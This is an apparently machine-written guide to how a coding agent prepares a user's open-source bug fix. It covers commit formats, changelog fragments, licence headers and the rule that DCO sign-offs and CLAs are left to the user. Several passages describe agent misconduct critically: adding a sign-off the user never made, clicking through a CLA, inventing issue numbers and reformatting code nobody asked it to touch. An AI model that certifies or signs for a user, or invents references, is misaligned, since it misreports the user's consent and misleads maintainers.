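Once the user has decided to send the date fix upstream, and if the project accepts AI-written code, the agent can do most of the remaining preparation. It can write the commit message and changelog entry and add a licence identifier to a new file, because these don't depend on who writes them. It leaves the sign-off to the user, because that does depend on who makes it. The agent first has to find the project's rules, which may be in several places, and some may be out of date.

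### Finding the rule in force

The agent should look at the automated checks and the most recently merged commits, as well as the written rules it searched for a ban on AI help. The pull request template, a form that GitHub copies into the description of each new pull request, is often in a hidden folder called `.github`, so an agent can miss it. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) gives the example of llama.cpp, a program for running language models. Some of its rules on AI are in AGENTS.md, but those on disclosure and verification are in the contributing guide and the template. An agent may read AGENTS.md without opening the other two, which a human developer usually would open.

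Most projects have no instruction file for agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 26%. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 37% required the Conventional Commits format. Of those with rules on pull request descriptions, 24% told agents to fill in the project's template and 23% told them to link related issues. A language model classified the rules and Zarzycki did not correct its results, so the percentages are approximate.

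These files also vary in how well they reflect what the maintainers want. About 16% of the instruction sets had signs of an `/init` command, which has a coding agent draft the file. Such a draft may describe habits that the agent inferred from the code but no maintainer chose. Zarzycki also found that 74% of the instructions came without a reason, so an agent often can't tell from the text whether a rule still matters.

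If the sources disagree, the agent should give most weight to a check that blocks merging. If such a check enforced a rule that the maintainers had dropped, it would hold up every pull request until someone fixed it, whereas an outdated sentence in the guide can stay there for years without blocking anyone. Suppose the date library's guide tells contributors to add a line to `CHANGES.md`, but a check requires a new file in the `changes` folder. The agent should add the file and leave `CHANGES.md` alone.

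Recent merges are the next best evidence, provided they are comparable to the user's change. Bug fixes by outside contributors show what the maintainers ask of someone like the user, but maintainers may skip steps in their own commits, and bots follow different rules. If the merges are inconclusive, the agent can follow the most recently updated text or the text most specific to this kind of change.

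An automated check covers only what a program can test. A written rule that no check covers still applies unless merged patches show that the maintainers have stopped enforcing it. Even then, as with AI bans, an exception for insiders doesn't extend to the user.

Checks can also pass for the wrong reason. Towncrier, a tool that assembles changelogs, has a command that tests whether a branch adds a changelog file. According to the documentation of an older version, the test skips any branch that edits the main changelog, because such an edit normally means someone is preparing a release. A contributor to the date library who followed the outdated guide and edited the main changelog would therefore pass the check despite putting the entry in the wrong place.

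The same command compares the branch with `origin/master` by default. In a contributor's clone, `origin` is usually the fork, which may be months behind upstream. The comparison would then include changelog files that other people have added since, and the user's branch could pass without a file of its own. The agent can avoid this by naming the right branch:

`towncrier check --compare-with upstream/main`

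An agent may read a rule and still not follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions from 268 repositories with 6,541 commits by coding agents. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and others they almost never followed. So an agent should compare its finished commit with the rules it found, and run the project's checks where it can.

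### How release tools read "fix" and "feat"

In the Conventional Commits format, a blank line separates the first line from an optional longer explanation. Trailers, which the specification calls footers, come last. Projects can add types besides `fix` and `feat`, such as `docs` for documentation.

Some projects use a program to read these messages and publish releases automatically. One widely used tool, semantic-release, runs after every successful build of the release branch. It collects the commits since the last release, uses their messages to work out the next version number and write the release notes, and publishes the new version. The first word of the user's commit message can therefore affect what other people install shortly after the merge.

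Suppose the date library is at version 2.4.1 and the fix is the only change since then.

| Commit message | Next version |
|---|---|
| Starts with `fix(parser):` | 2.4.2 |
| Starts with `feat(parser):` | 2.5.0 |
| Has any type, plus a `BREAKING CHANGE:` trailer | 3.0.0 |
| Starts with `docs:` | No release |
| Starts with `fxi(parser):` | No release, because the tool doesn't recognise the type |

If the agent mislabels the date fix as `docs`, the maintainers may merge it without releasing a new version, and everyone who installs the published version will still get 1926. Labelling a breaking change as `fix` is worse, because the change can then go out as a patch version, which many programs install automatically, rather than a major version, which they install only after a person approves it.

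The library's maintainers might call the date fix a repair or a breaking change, because a museum that uses the library to read "7 Oct 26" in old letters may depend on getting 1926. The agent can look up how the maintainers labelled earlier changes to the parser's guesses. If that doesn't settle it, the agent should use `fix` and mention the museum's problem in the draft pull request description, so that a maintainer can change the label before merging.

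The agent also has to read the project's settings, because projects adapt the format. According to *Commit Parsing*, Python Semantic Release also makes a patch release for `perf`, the type for speed improvements, by default, and a project can change which types trigger one. *OEP-51*, the commit rules for the online-learning platform Open edX, adopts the specification with its own set of types and expressly rejects the better-known set from the web framework Angular. The *Commit message guide* for Blockly, a visual programming library, has contributors mark a breaking change with an exclamation mark after the type. The specification allows that too, but the instructions for semantic-release specify the `BREAKING CHANGE:` trailer.

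The author can easily correct a mistake before the merge by rewording the commit. The specification also says contributors needn't follow the format if the maintainers squash each pull request, or combine its commits into one, because a maintainer then writes the final message. In such a project, the agent should put the prefix in the pull request's title if recent titles have one, but it needn't format the individual commits.

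### The kernel's subject line and Fixes trailer

The first line of a Linux kernel commit message starts with the affected part of the kernel instead of a type, then summarises the change, as in `x86: fix eflags tracking`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the summary can be at most 70–75 characters long and should cover both what the patch changes and why the change might be necessary. It should also be in the imperative mood, as if the author were giving orders to the code.

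A bug fix also needs a trailer that identifies the commit in which the bug first appeared. If the date library followed the kernel's rules, the message might include these lines, in which the commit ID is invented:

```
parser: Read two-digit years in the current century

Fixes: 3f9c1a7b2d4e ("parser: Accept two-digit years")
```

The ID must be at least 12 characters long, because the kernel's history is so large that a shorter one can match more than one commit. The developers who maintain older kernel versions use the trailer to decide which versions should get the fix. If the agent names the wrong commit, they may leave the bug in an affected version or patch one that never had it.

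An agent can usually find the right commit by looking up which one last changed the faulty line, or by testing older versions until it reaches one without the bug. The first method is quicker but less reliable, since the last commit may only have changed the line's indentation. If the agent can't identify the commit, it should leave the trailer out and tell the user. The Linux kernel documentation tells AI assistants to state explicitly what they could not do, because maintainers already waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

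A kernel commit message also has to make sense to outsiders. A `Closes:` trailer can link to a public bug report, but the documentation forbids links to private bug trackers. Comments that matter only during review go below a line of three hyphens, and the maintainers' tools remove them when applying the patch.

### Changelog entries and the missing number

Many projects keep their changelog in one file, and every contributor adds a line at the same place. Git can't determine which of two new lines should come first, so it reports a conflict that someone has to resolve. GitLab (2015), which had more than 700 contributors at the time, found that merging one contribution immediately broke every other waiting contribution.

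With 20 patches waiting, the last 19 each need at least one repair before they can merge. If every author repairs their patch after each merge, that makes 190 repairs (19 + 18 + … + 1). In *Eliminate merge conflicts on ChangeLog.md*, a developer at the Internet Systems Consortium, which makes network software, complained that merging four issues took a whole day.

GitLab added 100 placeholder lines to its changelog, let contributors insert entries at random places among them, and reported 90% fewer conflicts. A reader suggested a simpler solution, a Git setting that keeps both sides' lines when they conflict, and GitLab decided to try it.

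In other projects, each contributor adds a small file, called a fragment, instead of editing the shared changelog. At release time, a tool combines the fragments into the changelog and deletes them. In Towncrier's *Tutorial*, the file name consists of an issue number or other identifier and a type, such as `412.bugfix`. Two contributors' fragments can't conflict unless they have the same name.

The agent may not have a pull request number when it writes the changelog fragment. Like the python-dateutil guide, *Changelog Fragments* for Iris, a library for weather and climate data, requires the number of a pull request that nobody has opened yet. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in the same sequence, so if the agent guesses by adding one to the latest number, someone else's bug report could take that number first. The release notes would then link the user's fix to an unrelated discussion.

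Some projects make it easier to name a changelog fragment. BeeWare's *Adding change information for release notes*, which covers a family of Python tools, has contributors use the issue's number if there is one and the pull request's number otherwise. BeeWare warns that in the second case the first automated check will fail because the fragment doesn't exist yet, and the contributor then adds it in an update. openSUSE's *Adding News Fragments* also accepts a plus sign and a short description when there is no number. py-mine has a command that looks up the number of the open pull request and creates the fragment.

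For the date fix, the agent can name the fragment after upstream's issue 412 if the project allows issue numbers and the agent has confirmed that the issue is about two-digit years. If the project requires a pull request number, the agent should put the finished text in its report and add the file once the number exists. It should also warn the user about the failed check, which they might otherwise mistake for a fault in the code.

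A changelog entry needs different wording from a commit message, because its readers may know nothing about the code. In BeeWare's example, the commit message reads "Apply stronger regular expression check to disallow project names that begin with digits." The changelog entry reads "Project names can no longer begin with a number." If a release tool builds the changelog from commit messages, the commit's first line has to be clear to users as well.

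### Licence headers on new and edited files

For a new file, the agent should copy the SPDX identifier exactly from the project's licence file and neighbouring files. `GPL-2.0-only` and `GPL-2.0-or-later` look similar, but the second also lets people use the code under later versions of the licence. An agent that writes the wrong one misstates the terms on which the user is offering the code.

If the agent edits `parser.py`, it should leave the existing header unchanged, even if it is incomplete or in an old style. Correcting the header would be a separate change, and an agent usually doesn't know enough about the file's history to say who wrote the file. If the agent moves code from an existing file into a new one, it should copy the old copyright notices too.

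Many headers also name a copyright holder, and the user has to supply that name. The agent can see a name and email address in Git's settings, but they identify the person who makes the commit. The copyright in code that someone writes at work often belongs to the employer, and a freelancer's contract may assign it to a client. It may also be unclear whether anyone holds copyright in a file that an AI wrote largely by itself. The agent can ask:

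> The project requires a copyright line in each new file. Should the one in the new test name you, your employer or someone else?

If every file in the project uses a collective copyright line such as "The date library's contributors", the agent can copy it and doesn't need to ask whose name to put in the licence header.

### What the licence requires of anyone who distributes a copy

The rules covered so far in this section matter only to someone who wants a patch merged. The library's licence, however, sets conditions for distributing a modified copy, and these apply even if the user never contacts the maintainers. A company that ships customers a product containing its own repaired version of the date library has no reason to write upstream's changelog entry, but it has to comply with the licence.

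Section 2 of the GNU General Public License, version 2, requires modified files to carry prominent notices "stating that you changed the files and the date of any change". Anyone who distributes the modified program must also license the whole work to all third parties under the same licence, without charging for the licence itself. If the program normally reads commands interactively, it must display a short notice on starting about copyright and the lack of a warranty.

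Section 4 of the Apache License 2.0 also requires prominent notices in changed files, but doesn't require a date. Distributors must give recipients a copy of the licence and keep the relevant copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source code. If the original includes a NOTICE text file, they must pass on its relevant attributions. They can offer their own modifications under different terms, which the GPL doesn't allow.

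These conditions lead to a difference that an agent could easily get backwards. A distributed private version may need this comment at the top of `parser.py`:

`# Modified by Example Ltd on 12 November 2026: changed how two-digit years are read.`

Upstream's maintainers would probably ask the user to remove such a comment from a pull request, since their Git history already records who changed what and when. A customer who receives only the files doesn't have that history. Strictly speaking, pushing a change to a public fork also distributes a modified copy, but contributors rarely add notices there because anyone who visits the fork can see its history.

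A copy that stays on the user's own computer generally creates none of these duties. If the agent knows that the modified library will go to customers, it should mention the licence's conditions even if the user has ruled out contributing upstream. It can add the change notice once the user confirms the name, but it should leave questions about licensing the whole product to the user or a lawyer.

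### One fix for two destinations

Some users want the fix in their company's build today and upstream later. The company may want them to start every commit message with a ticket number, while the maintainers want `fix(parser):` and can't open the company's tickets. The agent can satisfy both by keeping a separate branch for each.

It should start with the clean one, based on upstream's latest code:

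```
git fetch upstream
git switch -c fix-two-digit-years upstream/main
```

The agent makes the fix on this branch and commits it with its test, in upstream's format. It puts the changelog fragment in a second commit. It then switches to the company's branch, called `internal` here, and copies over only the first commit:

```
git switch internal
git cherry-pick --edit COMMIT_ID
```

The `--edit` option lets the agent replace the message with one in the company's format, such as `DATE-1187: Read two-digit years in the current century`. The fragment stays out of the internal version because it is in a separate commit.

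Starting from the company's branch would be riskier. If that branch has twenty private patches, a pull request made from it would include all twenty unless the agent removed them, and it might miss one. According to the kernel documentation, contributors should also base their patches on a public version, because reviewers can't use a base that exists only inside a company.

A separate branch also helps with an ordinary submission. BeeWare's *Fixing an issue* explains that reviewers can't make small corrections themselves if the contributor submits from their fork's main branch. The contributor also loses the clean copy they would need to start a second contribution.

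Before the user submits anything, the agent should list the commits and changes that the pull request would make public:

```
git log upstream/main..fix-two-digit-years
git diff upstream/main...fix-two-digit-years
```

The agent should look for ticket numbers, customers' names and internal server addresses. It should also show the user the author's email address on each commit, since some people don't want their work email in a public project's history.

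If the company runs an old release, the commit may not apply cleanly to both branches. The agent then has to adapt the internal version and test it separately.

### The date fix, private and submitted

Suppose the date library uses Conventional Commits, accepts issue numbers in changelog fragment names and requires SPDX headers on new files. The agent edits `parser.py` and adds a test in a new file, `tests/test_two_digit_years.py`. The code and the test are the same in both versions.

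If the user has ruled out a submission, the agent can write this commit message:

```
Read two-digit years in the current century

The parser added 1900 to every two-digit year, so "7 Oct 26" became
a day in 1926. It now chooses the century from today's date.

This is a local patch. Upstream's issue 412 is about the same bug, so
drop this commit when an upstream release includes a fix.
```

The private patch has no changelog entry and no header on the test file. The last paragraph of its commit message is the most useful part for whoever updates the library next year. It spells out "upstream's issue 412" because a company's hosting service might turn `#412` into a link to the company's own issue 412.

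For a submission, the agent writes:

```
fix(parser): read two-digit years in the current century

The parser added 1900 to every two-digit year, so "7 Oct 26" became
a day in 1926. Choose the century from today's date instead.

Refs: #412
```

It leaves out the paragraph about the local patch, which would make no sense upstream. The `Refs:` trailer links the commit to the issue. The changelog fragment, `changes/412.bugfix.md`, contains one sentence for users:

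`Dates with two-digit years, such as "7 Oct 26", no longer end up in the wrong century.`

The new test file begins with two comment lines, once the user, Jane Doe, has told the agent that she holds the copyright herself:

```
# SPDX-FileCopyrightText: 2026 Jane Doe <jane@example.com>
# SPDX-License-Identifier: Apache-2.0
```

The existing header in `parser.py` stays the same. If the project requires a sign-off, Jane adds it to the commit message after reviewing the patch.

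If the user decides to submit after the private version is finished, the agent can add these parts then. It also has to move the commit to a branch based on upstream, and should run the tests again if upstream has changed in the meantime.

### Mistakes and how to spot them

The agent can find most mistakes in a prepared patch by reading its own diff, the list of lines that the patch adds and removes. This command summarises the diff by file:

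`git diff --stat upstream/main...fix-two-digit-years`

For the date fix, it should show a few changed lines in `parser.py`, a new test file and a new fragment.

| Mistake | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A changelog edit in a private copy | Updates from upstream keep stopping at the changelog, although the code merges cleanly | Remove the edit and keep any notes in the commit message |
| An invented issue or pull request number | The link leads to an unrelated discussion or an error page | Open every number and read its title, or leave the number out |
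| Headers on files that the patch didn't create | The diff changes the first lines of old files | Restore those lines |
| Unrelated reformatting | The summary lists hundreds of lines for a two-line fix | Undo it, and format only the lines that the patch changes |
| A misspelt or wrong commit type | A message check fails, or the expected release never appears | Reword the commit before the merge, or tell the maintainers afterwards |
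| A company ticket in a public message | A number or link that outsiders can't open | Reword the commit before anyone pushes it |

A private line at the top of the changelog can annoy a user for years, because upstream's maintainers edit that part of the file with almost every change, and the line may cause a merge conflict whenever the user updates. A private line in `parser.py` causes a conflict only if upstream changes the same part of the parser, and then the user probably does want to look at it.

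Invented numbers are harder to notice, because `#1234` looks the same whether it is real or not. An agent that has seen thousands of changelog entries ending in a number can easily produce another. The earlier sample entry with `gh pr #1234` would be wrong in a real patch unless pull request 1234 was the user's own.

Agents often reformat code unintentionally, when an editor or style tool rewrites a whole file on saving. If the project's own style check requires changes to old lines, the agent should put them in a separate commit or ask the user whether the maintainers want them at all. The kernel's developers treat their style checker as a guide and accept a violation if the code looks better that way.

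## Leaving sign-offs and contributor agreements to the user

Once the agent has prepared the commit message, changelog entry and licence header, the date fix may lack only a sign-off or a signed contributor licence agreement (CLA). Jane Doe, the user, wants the maintainers to merge the fix. If they require her signature, getting it is part of the task, but the agent can't sign for her.

If the agent added a sign-off on its own, the automated check would pass, but the maintainers wouldn't have the statement they asked for and couldn't easily tell. The agent can still prepare everything else, so that Jane needs only a few minutes to read the patch and decide whether to sign off.

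### What Jane would certify

Version 1.1 of the DCO has four clauses. A contributor who signs off certifies that at least one of clauses (a), (b) and (c) applies, without having to say which, and accepts clause (d).

| Clause | What the contributor certifies | What the agent can't know | Difficulty with AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | They created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the licence indicated in the file | Whether an employer or client has rights in the work | A user who only asked for a fix may not have created any of it |
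| (b) | As far as they know, the contribution builds on work under a suitable open-source licence, which lets them submit it with changes | Whether the user or a colleague pasted in code from elsewhere | Neither the user nor the agent can reliably trace generated lines to an earlier work |
| (c) | Somebody who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave them the contribution directly, and they haven't changed it | Who that person was and what they certified | An agent isn't a person, so it can't be the earlier certifier |
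| (d) | They agree that the contribution is public, and that the project may keep and redistribute a record of it, including their personal details, indefinitely | Whether the user accepts this, and for which email address | None |

Clause (b) probably fits the date fix best, because the patch changes two lines of a parser whose licence Jane can read. Clause (c) would fit if she were forwarding a colleague's patch unchanged.

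Jane also has to consider who owns her work. According to QEMU's *Code provenance*, when an employer holds the copyright, a sign-off can indicate that the employee has permission to contribute. Jane can check her contract or ask her manager.

The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes the certificate as a one-way statement by the contributor. It is not a contract and grants no licence, so the maintainers get only Jane's word from a sign-off.

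### Whether anyone can certify AI-written code

Developers who object to signing off AI-written code worry about two separate things, that nobody may own the code and that someone unknown to the contributor may own it.

The first worry is about copyright. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that people have traditionally understood copyright to exist only for human-created work. The Apache Software Foundation's *US copyright law and AI* cites a 2025 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which held that an AI can't be an author. The court left open how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work for copyright to apply.

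The strongest published case for signing off anyway is Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source*, which the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland attributes to the company's technology chief, Chris Wright, and its lawyer Richard Fontana. They argue that nobody has ever interpreted the DCO to require every line to be a person's own creative expression. Source files already mix protected and unprotected material, and developers sign off on both. They see the DCO as a matter of responsibility, meaning that contributors believe they have the right to submit the code and maintainers can expect them to have done some checking first.

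This answers the first worry better than the second. Models learn from large amounts of code under many licences and sometimes reproduce some of it. Berrangé makes the strongest case against signing off in *docs*, the 2025 patch that introduced QEMU's ban. His policy requires contributors to fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. He argues that they can't do this for generated code because there is no consensus on its licensing, so they can't credibly claim to satisfy clause (b) or (c).

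Red Hat replies that it has seen no credible evidence of widely used tools systematically copying substantial portions of their training data. It recommends turning on any feature that flags matches with existing code. It also acknowledges its commercial interest in the success of AI.

The two sides mainly disagree about how sure a contributor has to be, and the DCO's wording gives each some support. Under clause (b), contributors certify the earlier work's licence only to the best of their knowledge, but under clause (a) they certify without qualification that they have the right to submit the contribution. For a two-line date fix, Red Hat's position seems more convincing, because two lines leave little room to copy anything that copyright protects. It would be less convincing for a new 2,000-line module.

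In May 2026, Bonzini proposed a similar division for QEMU in *QEMU relaxes policy on AI-generated contributions*. He wanted to allow AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes, which developers can easily undo if a copyright problem emerges. AI help with core code would still be banned unless a maintainer agreed beforehand. He thought the legal question was still open, but noted that projects which accept AI-assisted code had so far avoided serious legal trouble. An agent should check QEMU's current policy before assuming the proposal took effect.

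Kernel developers had argued about the same problem a year earlier. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know whether generated code was free of other people's copyright. Sasha Levin answered that the submitter's sign-off exists for this purpose. Corbet doubted that submitters could judge this any better than maintainers could.

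His doubt is reasonable, but the agent can help a little. Jane may not know what the agent read while working, so if it adapted the century rule from another library or a forum answer, it should tell her which lines it adapted and what licence the original has.

### What Git's sign-off option does

Git can write the sign-off itself. With the option `-s`, or `--signoff`, the command `git commit` adds a line with the name and email address from Git's settings. Suppose Jane's laptop has her work address in those settings. Whoever runs `git commit -s` on it gets this line:

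`Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane.doe@employer.example>`

The command produces the same result whether Jane or the agent runs it, and whether or not anyone has read the code. Automated DCO checks only look for a line in the right format.

Git's developers have long refused to let users turn on automatic sign-offs by default. Hamano (2020), who maintains Git, defended the view that signing off is "a conscious act" and that automating it would weaken its legal meaning. The question kept coming up, so Hamano (2025), in *commit*, posted an explanation for Git's list of frequently asked questions. If software routinely added sign-offs, someone could later argue that theirs had appeared out of habit, without intent to certify.

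An agent that adds `-s` to every commit recreates the default that Git's developers rejected. A standing instruction such as "always commit with `-s`" does the same, because Jane would have written it before the patch existed.

The one exception is Git's `format.signoff` setting, which the same explanation calls a historical mistake. It can add a sign-off automatically when Git turns commits into patches for email. An agent preparing such patches should therefore use `git format-patch --no-signoff` until Jane has reviewed them.

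People also confuse sign-offs with cryptographic signatures. A cryptographic signature lets others check which key signed a commit and whether anyone has altered it since. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), GitHub's coding agent has signed each of its commits this way since April 2026, and the site labels them "Verified". The label confirms that the commit came from the agent, but it is no evidence that a person has read the code or certified anything.

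### The kernel's rule

According to the Linux kernel documentation, "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Levin proposed the rule after the 2025 Maintainers Summit, originally as part of the project's README file. Corbet suggested a separate document and applied the patch when nobody objected.

The person who submits the patch has to review the code, check its licensing, take full responsibility for it and add the sign-off themselves.

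The documentation also has a procedure for agents that find and fix bugs. The agent commits a working fix without a sign-off and runs `scripts/get_maintainer.pl` to find out who should receive the patch. It then leaves the result for the user to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself".

### When the user says "sign it off"

Suppose Jane has read the diff and the DCO, and tells the agent, "That's fine, sign it off for me." She could reasonably say that she has certified the patch and the agent is only typing. People have long let others type for them, and QEMU's documentation even includes shortcuts for adding the sign-off line in a text editor.

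Some sources support her view. According to the Linux Foundation, the DCO doesn't require this particular line, and projects have sometimes recorded a contributor's certification in other ways. Jane can therefore certify her contribution without typing the line. Takhar (2026) argued in *Adopt a Developer Certificate of Origin and an AI disclosure tag*, a discussion at RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices, that the developer who adds a commit signs off on it, wherever the code came from.

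Jane is right about who certifies, but that doesn't settle who may add the sign-off line. The kernel's rule has no exception for an agent following an instruction. Other guidance is less strict.

| Guidance | May an agent type the line at the user's request? |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | No |
| QEMU | Not addressed. The author takes responsibility for the whole patch, including any AI-generated parts |
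| Linux Foundation's general DCO page | Not addressed. Other ways of recording the certification are possible |
| Git's manual | Not addressed. It tells contributors to ask each project how it uses sign-offs |

If the project's rules don't cover this, an agent that types the sign-off line after such a clear request hasn't certified anything in Jane's place. The request has to be clear because "Sign it off" can also mean "finish it", and "Looks good, ship it" isn't a certification if Jane has never heard of the DCO.

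The agent should normally give Jane the command instead. Running it takes her a few seconds, also complies with the kernel's rule, and leaves no doubt about who signed off.

A sign-off can also end up on code the user has never seen, because Git normally keeps the old message, including the sign-off, when somebody amends a commit. If Jane signs the patch on Monday and the agent rewrites the century rule on Tuesday after a review comment, the amended commit still has her sign-off. The agent should remove the line whenever it changes a signed commit, and ask her to review and sign the new version.

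### What a contributor agreement adds

A CLA is a contract, so Jane would be granting rights as well as making a statement. In an individual CLA, she would typically give the project a copyright licence for everything she contributes, and often a patent licence too. In a corporate CLA, someone with authority to bind the company grants these rights for work by its employees.

If Jane's employer owns the date fix, she can't grant rights in it on her own. She may need the company's permission, or the company may have to sign the corporate form. The agent can find the agreement, point out the passage about employers and check whether the project requires a signature for a patch this small, but it shouldn't tell her that she is entitled to sign.

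Some projects let contributors sign an agreement by posting a comment. In the settings for Crush's *ci(cla): allow prs from github copilot*, a contributor signs by posting this sentence under the pull request: "I have read the Contributor License Agreement (CLA) and hereby sign the CLA." An agent with access to Jane's account could easily post that. If she hadn't read the agreement, the sentence would be false, but the project would still record her as having signed.

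### How bots match signatures to commits

A CLA bot compares the people named on each commit with a list of those who have signed. The Linux Foundation's *EasyCLA and Co-Author Compliance Guide* describes a service that also checks co-authors if the project's GitHub organisation has enabled this. The bot looks up each co-author's GitHub account using the email address in the Co-authored-by trailer. A private address works only if the co-author has already used it as the main author of a commit under another CLA. The bot can report "SIGNED AGREEMENT MISSING" if it finds the account but no valid signature, or "UNKNOWN COMMIT AUTHOR" if it can't find the account.

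Some coding agents complicate sign-offs and contributor agreements by recording themselves as the author. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), Copilot's cloud agent is the author of its commits, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author.

In March 2026, a CLA check blocked a patch to CPython, the standard version of Python, because the commits listed Copilot as their author and Copilot had no signed CLA. The contributor had used GitHub's agent to fix a bug that made a program hang. In the forum thread *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, the contributor blamed the co-author line, but one of Python's developers looked at the original commits and found that the bot doesn't check that line. It checks the author field. The contributor got past the check by rewriting the commits. The developer added that Claude Code on the web causes the same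 problem unless the user configures another author.

Some projects exempt the agent's account instead. Crush's developers added Copilot to a list of accounts that don't need to sign the contributor agreement. At Zed, a code editor, the check kept failing after a similar change because GitHub sometimes uses a second name for the same agent. Evers, in *collab*, had to add that name too.

After such an exemption, a passing check no longer shows that the person behind the commit has signed. Even without an exemption, the bots can't confirm this on their own. As the Python developer explained, anyone can type any name into Git's author field, so reviewers still have to notice when a commit names someone who isn't involved.

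For the date fix, Jane should be the commit author because she is responsible for the patch, and the commit should use an email address that the CLA bot can match to her signature. Co-author lines for agents need a separate check. In *ci*, Byrne (2026) added a test that fails any pull request to ComfyUI, an image-generation program, if it contains a Co-authored-by trailer from a known coding agent. The test is separate from a CLA check, though a failure would look much the same to a contributor. If Jane removes such a trailer, she still has to disclose the agent's help wherever the project requires it.

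### Whether an agent's click can bind the user

If the agent clicks "I agree" on a CLA page, the consequences for Jane may be legal as well as embarrassing. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), and the federal E-SIGN Act also applies to electronic transactions.

Under Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, the state's version of section 14 of the uniform act, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. A coding agent that accepts a CLA from an automated signing page looks a lot like this, so Jane might have an agreement she has never seen.

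A court would still have to decide whether the agent's act counts as hers, a question the uniform act covers separately in section 9. It might well matter whether she had told the agent to do whatever was necessary to get the fix merged. The law in other countries may differ.

Section 14 is about forming contracts, so it doesn't help an agent that wants to sign off under the DCO, which isn't a contract. It also doesn't make the statements in a CLA true. If Jane's employer owns the fix, a valid click would bind her to a promise she can't keep. An agent therefore has more reason not to click if the click might be valid than if it would have no effect.

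### Handing over the patch

The agent should hand over the date fix as a finished but unsigned branch, with a draft of the pull request's description. In its final message, the agent should tell Jane where the patch is, what it tested and didn't test, what she would be certifying, and which commands are left to run.

The agent also needs to check the email address before Jane signs, because under clause (d) it becomes part of a permanent public record. QEMU's developers generally expect the address in a sign-off to match the author's, so Jane should correct both together. Projects also differ on which names they accept. An older version of the kernel's instructions, *Sign your work*, ruled out pseudonyms, while QEMU accepts the name a contributor is known by in the community.

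Suppose the date library accepts AI-written code, requires contributors to disclose it and requires a sign-off. The agent has put the fix, the test and the changelog entry in one commit. It could write:

> The parser now reads "7 Oct 26" as a date in 2026. The fix is ready on the branch `fix-two-digit-years`, but I haven't signed it off or sent it anywhere. All the tests pass on Linux with Python 3.13, but I didn't test it on Windows or with older Python versions. The maintainers need you to certify that you have the right to submit this code. I wrote the two changed lines and the test, and I didn't copy them from another project I looked at. Before you certify it, could you read the patch and the Developer Certificate of Origin and, if you did this for work, check that your employer allows it? Git is set to your work address, which would become permanently public, so the commands below use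 your personal one. The last command opens the pull request form in your browser, where you can paste the description I drafted, which mentions that I wrote the fix.

It would then list the commands:

```
git switch fix-two-digit-years
git show
git config user.email jane@example.com
git commit --amend --no-edit --reset-author --signoff
git push -u origin fix-two-digit-years
gh pr create --web
```

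The second command displays the patch. The fourth makes Jane the author under her personal address and adds her sign-off. Nothing leaves her computer until she runs the fifth. If the patch consisted of several commits, she would need to sign off each one, because the DCO applies to every commit.

If the project has a CLA instead, the agent can leave out `--signoff` and replace the paragraph about certifying:

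> The maintainers also need a signed contributor agreement. Their bot will post a link once you open the pull request. I suggest reading the part about employers before you sign. I can explain any of the terms, but I can't accept them for you.

Once Jane has signed, she may prefer to have the agent push the branch and open the pull request. Unlike the signature, an ordinary pull request doesn't depend on who submits it, so the agent can do both if she asks, unless the project's rules forbid it, as the kernel's do for sending patches.

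### When a signature is wrong

The agent can print the author of each commit next to its sign-off:

`git log --format='%h %an <%ae> %(trailers:key=Signed-off-by)' upstream/main..fix-two-digit-years`

| Mistake | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A sign-off in the user's name on code they haven't read | The line is already there when the agent first presents the patch, or the user can't answer a reviewer's simple question | Remove the line, and let the user read the patch and decide |
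| An old sign-off on changed code | The code differs from the version that the user signed | Remove the line and ask for a new review |
| A CLA that the agent accepted by clicking through | A confirmation email the user didn't expect, or a signing comment they didn't write | Tell the user at once, so they can read the agreement and contact the project |
| A sign-off from the wrong work address | The address belongs to an employer or client who has nothing to do with the fix, or the CLA bot can't find the author | Change the address and sign again before pushing |
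| The agent as author | The CLA bot asks for a signature from Copilot or another tool | Make the user the author, if they accept responsibility for the patch |

Most of these problems are easy to fix while the commits are still only on Jane's computer. After a push, she can replace the commit on her fork, but other people may already have copies of the old one. Once an email address is in upstream's history, it will probably stay there.

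If an agent's false sign-off has already reached the maintainers, Jane should read the code first. If she can certify it, she can tell the maintainers what happened and submit a version she has signed herself. If she can't, perhaps because her employer won't allow it, she should withdraw the pull request and explain that the sign-off wasn't hers. The maintainers need to know this even if they have already merged the fix, because they may have to remove it.
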